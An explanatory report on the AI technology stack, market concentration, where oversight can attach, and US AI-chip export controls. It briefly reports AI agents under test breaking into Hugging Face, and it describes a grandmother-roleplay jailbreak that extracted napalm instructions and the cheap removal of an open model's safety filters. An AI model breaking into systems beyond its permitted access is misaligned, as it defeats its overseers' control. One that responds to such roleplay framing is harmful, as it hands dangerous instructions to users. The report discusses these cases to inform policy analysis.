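# The AI technology stack, from data-centre chips to applications, and where governance can attach

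## What are the layers of an AI system?

The AI technology stack is the chain of industries that produce an AI system. Each layer uses what the one below provides and supplies the one above. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the data centres that house them, the models that companies train there, the interfaces through which other companies access those models, and the products that people use. "Upstream" means nearer to the chips, and "downstream" means nearer to the final user. "AI supply chain" usually means the same thing as "AI technology stack", though some writers also include mines and gas suppliers.

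The central layer of the stack is the foundation model, a model trained on broad data that companies can adapt to many tasks. EU law regulates such models as "general-purpose AI models". One foundation model can serve thousands of products, so most companies that sell an AI product have never trained one. They pay to use another company's model, which often runs on a third company's machines.

### One question to a bank's chatbot

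Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot whether she can repay her mortgage early. The chatbot is the application, the only layer she sees. Its software combines her question with standing instructions (keep to the bank's own products, pass complaints to a person), and perhaps the terms of her loan, into one message. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use. It may have built the chatbot or bought it from a software firm. Whichever company built the chatbot on someone else's model is the downstream developer.

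The message goes to an API (application programming interface), through which outside software sends requests to a model that stays on its provider's servers. This layer controls access to the model. The provider's software checks that the bank has an account, counts the text in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for billing, and may screen for banned uses. The provider might be the company that developed the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a cloud company that resells it. Microsoft resells access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but has no operational control of the machines, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who has AI chips.

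The model produces the answer. It consists mainly of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. Software converts the bank's message into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in many stages, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Instead of using an outside API, the bank could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on machines that it owns or rents.

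Those machines are in a data centre, often owned by a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The operator supplies power, cooling and networking, and its software sends each message to servers that already hold a copy of the weights. The operator knows who pays for the servers. Some laws and proposals would also require it to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it is doing.

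The multiplication happens on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) traced a request to ChatGPT down the same path: the application called the model GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's Azure, which ran on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The layers remain the same, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has since signed cloud contracts with Google and Amazon as well.

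### How the model was made

The bank's customer waits a few seconds for her answer, but the model behind it took months to make, starting with the chips. A company such as Nvidia designs an accelerator chip, and TSMC fabricates it with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Narechania and Sitaraman put the price of these machines at up to $200 million each. The chip also needs fast memory, which Nvidia buys mainly from the South Korean firm SK Hynix.

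"Compute" means computing power, either as hardware or as the number of operations performed. The industry counts these in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. It measures chip speed in FLOP per second and training compute in total FLOP. US export controls use their own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

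Next, an operator joins thousands of accelerators into a cluster. Much of Anthropic's computing power sits on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the campus held Amazon-designed chips equivalent to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. The next layer is data. Developers gather text, images, audio and video from public and private sources, then clean and store them.

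In pre-training, the model starts with weights close to random. Software gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then fine-tunes it, which means training an existing model further to adapt it, typically on sample conversations and people's ratings of alternative answers. A bank or a software firm can fine-tune the model again for its own purposes. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to produce a capable model.

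Release is the last step. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an API, publish the weights on a model hub (a site that hosts models for download), or build the model into its own products.

### Why both training and inference need clusters

A rule of thumb gives the size of the job. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights costs about four more. Training therefore takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token and inference roughly two. (Many recent models use only some of their weights on any one token, and for those the sum counts only the weights in use.)

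Training a model with 65 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 65 billion × 1 trillion, or about 3.9 × 10²³, FLOP. One accelerator that sustains 150 trillion operations a second would need about 82 years. With 2,500 accelerators, training would take 12 days if they lost no time waiting for one another. That number of chips is realistic. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that Meta used $25 million worth of Nvidia's A100 chips to train a model of this size, LLaMA-65B, which comes to 2,500 chips at their price of $10,000 each.

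The links between chips matter so much because the chips have to wait for one another. They divide up the text, the model, or both, and after every step they must combine their corrections before any can continue. A slow network leaves thousands of expensive processors idle.

Inference takes far less arithmetic than training. One token from the same model takes 130 billion operations, less than a thousandth of a second's work for that accelerator. The obstacle is memory, because the model fills 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and an H100 holds only 80. At least two chips therefore have to share the model and exchange intermediate results for every token. Serving many users takes far more hardware. A 2023 estimate, which Narechania and Sitaraman also cite, put the requirement at eight GPUs for a single ChatGPT query in Microsoft's search engine Bing, and more than 20,000 eight-chip servers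 for all Bing users. Hardware and models have changed since, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

Training a model eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as people use it. By the third quarter of 2026, Google's APIs for its own models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

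### Four drawings of the stack

There is no settled number of layers, and the count depends on what the author wants to show. Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors interested in market power, describe four: hardware, cloud, models and applications. They split the model layer into data, the models themselves, and the hubs and APIs that give access to them. This division supports their case for antimonopoly rules because it shows where a few companies control access to the technology. They also think it helps a regulator find the right company, since an application's bias may originate with the firm that made the model.

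Gambacorta and Shreeti are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Their 2025 study of the same market, BIS paper 154, counts five layers because it treats training data as a layer of its own. Freely available text is running short, and companies with private data from their own users stand to gain, so a regulator worried about concentration should watch data separately.

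Jensen Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, also counts five layers, but he starts with energy and leaves out data. Huang was chief executive of Nvidia when he wrote the essay, and in it he argues for a building programme that he says still needs trillions of dollars. A chip seller has obvious reasons to describe AI as infrastructure. But energy does limit how much inference anyone can run, and the two academic diagrams leave it out.

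The Cambridge map in Liu and Turobov (2026), *AI supply chain country report*, is much more detailed, with 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is any distinct input, capability, service or enabling condition, from helium to chip design to data-centre capacity. The report compares what countries do in the supply chain with what their governments write about it. In 117 policy documents, about a third of all references to elements were to just four, including public subsidy and standards bodies, and a third of the 137 elements were never mentioned. The United Kingdom takes part in 41 elements, but its AI policies mention three, according to Infobae's *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026). The map also distinguishes where a supplier has its headquarters from where the work happens, which matters a great deal to a government that wants to impose a rule.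 Swiss companies are linked to nine elements and Swiss territory to only one, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one and Vietnamese territory to four.

| Used from here on | Narechania and Sitaraman | Gambacorta and Shreeti | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input: energy) | – | – | Energy |
| Chips | Hardware | Hardware | Chips |
| Data centres and cloud | Cloud | Cloud | Infrastructure |
| (input: data) | Within the model layer | Training data | – |
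| Models | Models | Foundation models | Models |
| Model access | Within the model layer | – | – |
| Applications | Applications | Applications | Applications |

A definition that is too broad makes it hard to set priorities, and one that is too narrow misses risks, according to *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. A list of 137 elements can help a government find a gas supplier it had overlooked, but it is far too long for working out who can see or stop a particular use of AI.

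The rest of this report uses five layers: chips, data centres and cloud, models, model access, and applications. Access is a separate layer because it determines who keeps control of a model after release. A developer handles every request if it sells access through an API, but none if it publishes the model's weights. Energy counts as an input to data centres. Data is mostly an input to models, although it also enters at the application layer, as the customer's loan terms did.

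### How few firms supply each layer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that together they account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips supplied 62.5% of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's supplied 25.4%, according to Epoch estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Many articles still give Nvidia over 90%, as Gambacorta and Shreeti do. Their figure differs partly because it dates from about 2024 and partly because it covers the market for specialised chips such as GPUs. Nvidia's position seems to be weakening. JPMorgan analysts put its share of leading developers' future computing agreements at 39%, compared with more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*.

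China is a separate market, largely because of US export controls. Nvidia accounted for 34% of accelerator shipments there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei for 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 units, 44% fewer than a year before.

More competition among chip designers does little to increase competition in the steps they depend on. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, and every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML's machines. For this reason, Kiplinger's investor guide *Think Your Portfolio Is Diversified?* treats chip design and chip manufacturing as separate layers. ASML itself relies on components from German and American companies.

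In the data-centre and cloud layer, AWS had 26% of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% between them, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). These shares cover all cloud infrastructure services (rented computing infrastructure, software platforms and hosted private clouds), whether or not customers use them for AI. AI-specific services make up about a third of that market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

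Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned chips providing 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare chips, Epoch AI converts each one into H100 equivalents using its peak 8-bit speed, which real workloads seldom reach. The estimate does not cover every owner.

Counts for models are older and less precise. Gambacorta and Shreeti report more than 300 foundation models on the market and say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta dominate. Both claims rest on evidence from about 2024, and the dominant firms they name include no Chinese company. By late 2026, JPMorgan's analysts attributed a large share of all token consumption to China's open-weight models. A safer claim is that few firms can afford to train a frontier model and that a larger group is not far behind.

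There is no good count of suppliers for model access. A closed model is available only from its developer and any cloud companies the developer allows to resell it. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model. Applications are the most crowded layer, but use is concentrated in particular products. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, and Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in 2026.

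### Where the picture misleads

Google operates at all five layers, which a diagram of the stack can suggest belong to separate companies. It designs its own accelerators, trains the Gemini models, sells API access to them and runs the Gemini app. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on its own chips. Google has also begun to supply these chips to other companies' data centres. A request to Gemini can pass through every layer without leaving Google, though the company depends on outside manufacturers for the chips.

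OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent most of their computing power, sometimes from competitors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built for its own models, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now also appear in Synergy's ranking of cloud providers because of the platforms they use to sell their models.

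Money also flows in both directions between layers. Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips, and OpenAI underwrites finance for data centres. David Widder, who studies the supply chain at the University of Texas at Austin, called the arrangement "a circular spaghetti" in Marketplace's interview *Circular spaghetti* (2026). He doubts that companies so closely tied to one another will police themselves. These ties at least make a firm's place in the diagram a poor guide to its interests.

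The diagram also leaves out the many models that never reach a customer. The systems that rank posts on Instagram are large models of the same family as chatbots, and outside estimates for mid-2025 had such recommendation work taking about half of Meta's AI chips. No outside developer calls these models through an API. A company can also start using a frontier model on its own code and research as soon as it is trained, weeks or months before announcing any product. During that time, the model's weights, data centre and users are all inside one firm, and rules that begin at release do not apply to it.

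## What makes a layer a good place for oversight?

A regulator who wants to influence how companies build and use AI has to choose which companies to regulate. Some layers of the stack are easy to control but reveal little about what people do with the technology, while others reveal a lot but are hard to control. The fullest argument about ease of control concerns compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is unusually governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

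### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs a lot of equipment in one place. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts even without cooling and networking. Its owner needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Clusters have grown since then, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic's Indiana campus had about 25 times as much computing power as that example cluster. An operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite photographs also don't show which models a data centre runs, so a regulator needs the operator's records to find out.

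Excludability means that someone can stop others from using a thing. Whoever holds a chip can do this, if necessary by unplugging it, and two companies can't use the same computing power at the same time. But once a developer has published a dataset, an algorithm or a model's weights, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original leaves the copies in circulation. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

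Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and networking capacity. Officials can use these figures to work out whether a cluster is big enough to train a model of a given size. A research team's talent has no comparable unit.

The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated around ASML and TSMC, so a government needs the cooperation of very few companies. A newcomer would need many years and billions of dollars to offer an alternative.

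### What a regulator can do with compute

Sastry and colleagues say these properties allow three things. One is visibility, or knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require cloud companies and developers to report very large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips.

Governments can also influence allocation, meaning who gets computing power and for what purpose. A government might subsidise compute for university researchers or for defensive work such as finding software flaws, or deny chips to a rival country, as US export rules do.

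The third criterion is whether rules can be enforced at that layer. A cloud company could cut off a developer that broke safety rules. More speculatively, engineers could design chips that would not run a very large training job unless several parties approved it.

The paper presents these as options, some of which still need basic research, and its authors disagree about which are desirable. Monitoring compute could expose private or commercially sensitive information, and controlling it could concentrate power. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. It acknowledges that better algorithms and hardware could make this approach less effective over time.

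### The same tests at the other layers

Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data and trained models on the four properties, and rated compute "high" on all of them. The table gives their ratings, with short reasons. They did not rate model access or applications, so the last two rows are judgements based on how companies run those layers.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
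|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High: large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | High: whoever holds a chip can deny access to it | High: chips are countable and have known speeds | High: very few firms make advanced chips |
| Data | Low: a copied dataset looks like any other file | Medium: owners can lock up private data but not published data | Medium: volume is easy to measure, quality is not | Low: data comes from countless sources |
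| Weights | Low: a copy is a file that runs on relatively few chips | Medium: a developer can keep weights private but cannot recall a published or stolen copy | Low: file size is a poor guide to what a model can do | High: few firms can train a frontier model |
| API access | High for the provider, which handles every request; low for a regulator without the provider's records | Medium: the provider can close an account, but the user may open another or switch models | High: providers count tokens for billing | High for closed models; low for open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can host |
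| Applications | Medium: public products are visible, internal tools often are not | Low: developers can rebuild a banned product on another model | Low: users are countable, but harm depends on what they do | Low: thousands of firms sell applications, though a few products dominate |

Timing matters most for model weights. Before release, one of a few companies holds a frontier model's weights, so a regulator knows which company to contact. Once the weights have been published or stolen, nobody can tell how many copies exist. API access is a good place for oversight as long as the provider keeps the weights private and users have no good open-weight substitute.

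### Easy to control, hard to aim

All four tests measure how easily an authority can control something. None of them measures whether the control will hit the harm.

Suppose a fraudster uses the same model as a bank's chatbot to write emails that appear to come from the bank. The chipmaker knows who bought the chips, but the chips do the same arithmetic for the fraudster as for the bank. The cloud operator knows who rents the machines. The API provider receives the text, but the text may be harmless. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email asking someone to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster never has to show the model. To ensure that its model never wrote phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to prevent it from writing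 any emails.

The bank, the email service and the victim can recognise the fraud much more easily, but there are many of them. This is the central trade-off. An upstream rule reaches thousands of products through a handful of firms, but it applies to harmful and harmless uses alike. A downstream rule can target the harm itself, but the regulator has to find and supervise far more companies, some of them abroad or deliberately hidden.

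Regulatory mistakes also do more damage upstream, because a badly drafted limit on foundation models affects every product built on them, while a badly drafted rule for mortgage chatbots affects only those chatbots.

### An older rule from internet law

Lawyers faced a similar choice when governments began to regulate the internet. In *The Layers Principle*, Solum and Chung (2004) proposed that the law should respect the internet's layered design. They counted six layers, with content at the top, then applications, then three layers of software that split data into packets and route them, and the physical cables and radio links at the bottom.

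Two working rules follow from the principle. Regulators should not make one layer treat data differently on the basis of information that exists only at another. And they should minimise the distance between the layer where they want an effect and the layer that they regulate. Solum and Chung give this distance a formula, the absolute difference between the two layers' positions:

D(x, y) = |O(x) − O(y)|

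O is a layer's position, from 1 for content to 6 for the physical layer. A rule about content has a distance of 0 if it acts on content and 5 if it acts on cables.

Solum and Chung's main example of a rule that crosses layers is a government that cuts its country's internet cables to keep out pornography. The rule is too broad because it also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers, and too narrow because determined users can still connect by telephone or satellite. Solum and Chung argue that rules which cross layers will always tend to fail in both ways, and that they make innovation more expensive. Tim Berners-Lee could build the World Wide Web cheaply because the layers below carried his data whatever it contained.

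The principle sets a strong presumption against crossing layers, but a regulator with a compelling reason may do so if no rule closer to the problem would work without an unacceptable burden. Solum and Chung rejected simple case-by-case balancing because each breach seems minor on its own. Programmers can work around one exception, but the burden grows steeply as exceptions accumulate. *Why Can't the English Learn How to Speak?*, a 2007 blog post, criticised other parts of the article but found their case for regulating one layer at a time reasonable.

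The warning about poor fit applies well to AI. If the layers are numbered from 1 for chips to 5 for applications, a limit on chip sales meant to stop phishing is at a distance of 4 from the harm. It would deprive banks and hospitals of chips while fraudsters kept using open-weight models.

The engineering argument is weaker for the AI stack than for the internet. The internet's designers separated its layers on purpose, and the software that routes packets does not need to read their contents. Most boundaries in the AI stack are commercial. An API provider already receives every request in full and its model writes the answer, so requiring the provider to screen for abuse would not mean redesigning the system.

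General-purpose models also make it harder to say which layer a problem lies in. Fraud is a problem of how a model is used. But if training gives a model the ability to find serious flaws in widely used software, or a developer guards its model's weights badly, the problem arguably lies in the model layer, and a rule for developers would not cross layers. Under the layers principle, a regulator should stay close to the problem, but people who disagree about where the problem lies can both cite the principle.

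### The case for regulating developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential case for rules on developers. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would cover. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

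The paper's case rests on three problems. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) illustrated them in a follow-up article with the same main title:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Testing can miss what a model is able to do. Researchers had access to GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered how much it helped to ask the model to "think step by step".
- **Deployment safety.** Users can get round the refusals that developers train into a model. In April 2023 one user obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a late grandmother telling a bedtime story.
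- **Proliferation.** An open model similar to GPT-3 appeared roughly two years after GPT-3 did. Researchers also removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that regulators know what developers are building, and ways to make companies comply, possibly including licences. Developers would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, use the findings to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it after release. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) later listed similar duties, including tests for dangerous capabilities and security measures.

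Sastry and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, argue that regulating how people use models is not enough because regulators will never find every deployment. A copy of a model runs on relatively few machines, so it is hard to detect, and a criminal group or hostile state that steals one will ignore the rules. Even a small deployment can do great harm, since one user with one copy could design a pathogen and share the design. A model can also be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

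Neither group wants to regulate only developers. Anderljung and Korinek accept that rules close to the harm can deal with many of the problems, and they praise plans to have makers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous pathogens. They compare AI to aviation, in which regulators approve the aircraft and also decide who may fly it and where it may land. They also concede that training compute, the usual trigger for developer rules, is a crude measure because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

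### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor think focusing on models is a mistake because safety depends on context that a model usually lacks. They make this argument about phishing and extend it to biology. Much of the information a bioterrorist would want is already online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most of their questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model that reliably refused to help would have to refuse nearly all bioengineering questions.

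Some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. For most misuse, though, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences at the points attackers target. Email filters and lists of malicious websites, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They do give model providers one substantial job, which is to monitor and report misuse. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for this work, because an investigator who can review an account's hundreds of requests, perhaps after an attack has come to light, has far more evidence than a model judging one request.

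Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), turns this into a general approach called resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They rank the points of control from governments down through model developers, application developers and deployers to end users, and usually prefer the lowest one that works. They argue that developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every use, so the law should not hold them responsible for risks that arise from a particular use. They also warn that if thousands of products depend on a few approved models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows.

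*AI as Normal Technology* still supports some rules upstream, such as transparency requirements for developers, and it does not endorse every rule about use. Labelling a whole field such as hiring "high-risk", for example, puts software that only reads scanned documents in the same category as software that makes decisions about people. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell adds that the argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

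### Where the two sides still disagree

Both sides accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, while Anderljung and Korinek would act earlier, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data or limiting who can use the most dangerous systems. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support it. Phishing is their best case because the text is harmless in itself and good filters already exist, so it is a much less useful guide to harms for which nobody has built a filter.

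It is also a poor guide to harms that involve no outside user. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines several incidents from 2026, including one in July when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model hub Hugging Face. Better security at Hugging Face, which *AI as Normal Technology* would recommend, might have stopped them. But a rule for banks, employers or other deployers would not have applied, because OpenAI was still testing the agents itself. The article finds that even the EU's requirement that developers report such incidents has important limitations.

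Researchers also disagree about evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to justify restricting people's freedom. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a reply to calls to wait for proof of harm, compares their position to that of politicians who opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. The comparison is a little unfair, since their *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments require monitoring of AI use and failures to obtain better evidence.

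In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set a high bar for measures that act before harm appears, burden companies for what malicious users might do, or bypass normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls work in part because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict more and more research and publication.

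This is a serious objection to Sastry and colleagues, who see chips as such a bottleneck. The two positions are compatible only if chip controls slow the spread of a capability without preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor see export controls this way, as a modest measure that delays the spread by a few months at most.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use the time. Anderljung and Korinek wanted software makers to use a model that can find security flaws, and fix those flaws, before hackers could get the model. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept a version of this and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply from 2026, rejects their view of AI as merely another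 tool but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must keep pace with attackers. The two sides still disagree strongly about licences for frontier models and limits on publishing weights, where a delay of a few months would require much greater sacrifices.

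## What do limits on selling AI chips achieve?

The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow Chinese progress in AI. It has rewritten the rules several times since, partly because Nvidia kept designing new chips that complied with them and partly because the government changed its mind about how many sales to allow.

### How an export control works

Under US export controls, anyone who wants to send a chip above a set performance threshold to a listed country needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS also sets the review policy for applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse nearly all of them, and under case-by-case review they weigh each one. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

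China belongs to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls also cover chips made outside the United States, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia, because the US claims authority under the foreign direct product rule over advanced chips made with American technology. A controlled chip remains controlled even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

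The performance threshold depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Multiplying by bit length puts long and short operations on one scale. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can also do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result. The table applies this calculation to other chips, using the peak speeds their makers publish.

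| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) does not include memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. The H20 is poor for training but much better for inference, where memory often limits a chip's performance.

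### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both of two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800) and one for the speed of the links between chips. It stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same chips with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed threshold, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it could sell to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one.

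Chips were also reaching China through other countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system and controlled exports of the weights of some closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

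Meanwhile, the administration made direct sales to China easier. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, and AMD's MI325X is just below them. Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips, including the B200, are well above them.

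The January rule came with conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for US customers.
- Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the country, though it may test a sample from each batch.
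- The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely.

The easier review applies only to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned sites elsewhere, so a Chinese company could get a licence for H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. It is unclear whether sales ever reached that scale. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October, according to Bloomberg's Eastland.

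The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. BIS decides case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Buyers with a US headquarters need no licence if the exporter reports the recipients, models and quantities of chips each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

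The five-country licence is a much smaller version of what the Diffusion Rule attempted. It makes Malaysia and Singapore harder to use as transit points, but smugglers can route chips through a country it doesn't cover, which BIS would then have to add.

The November rule also covers designers who could get around limits on sales by paying a foreign factory to make their chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips. BIS has removed two of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from China or one of several other groups of countries, so these designers now generally need US approval. The change also hurts friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that do not already have approval.

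### The bills in Congress

Three bills would tighten these controls and write them into law. As of 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed them, but leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures were likely to pass, though the White House could still press for changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers the first chance to buy AI chips.

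The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version introduced in the House also gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences, during which it could block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A House committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January. The January H200 decision helps explain the bill's appeal in Congress, because current law lets an administration reopen the Chinese market by changing its own review policy.

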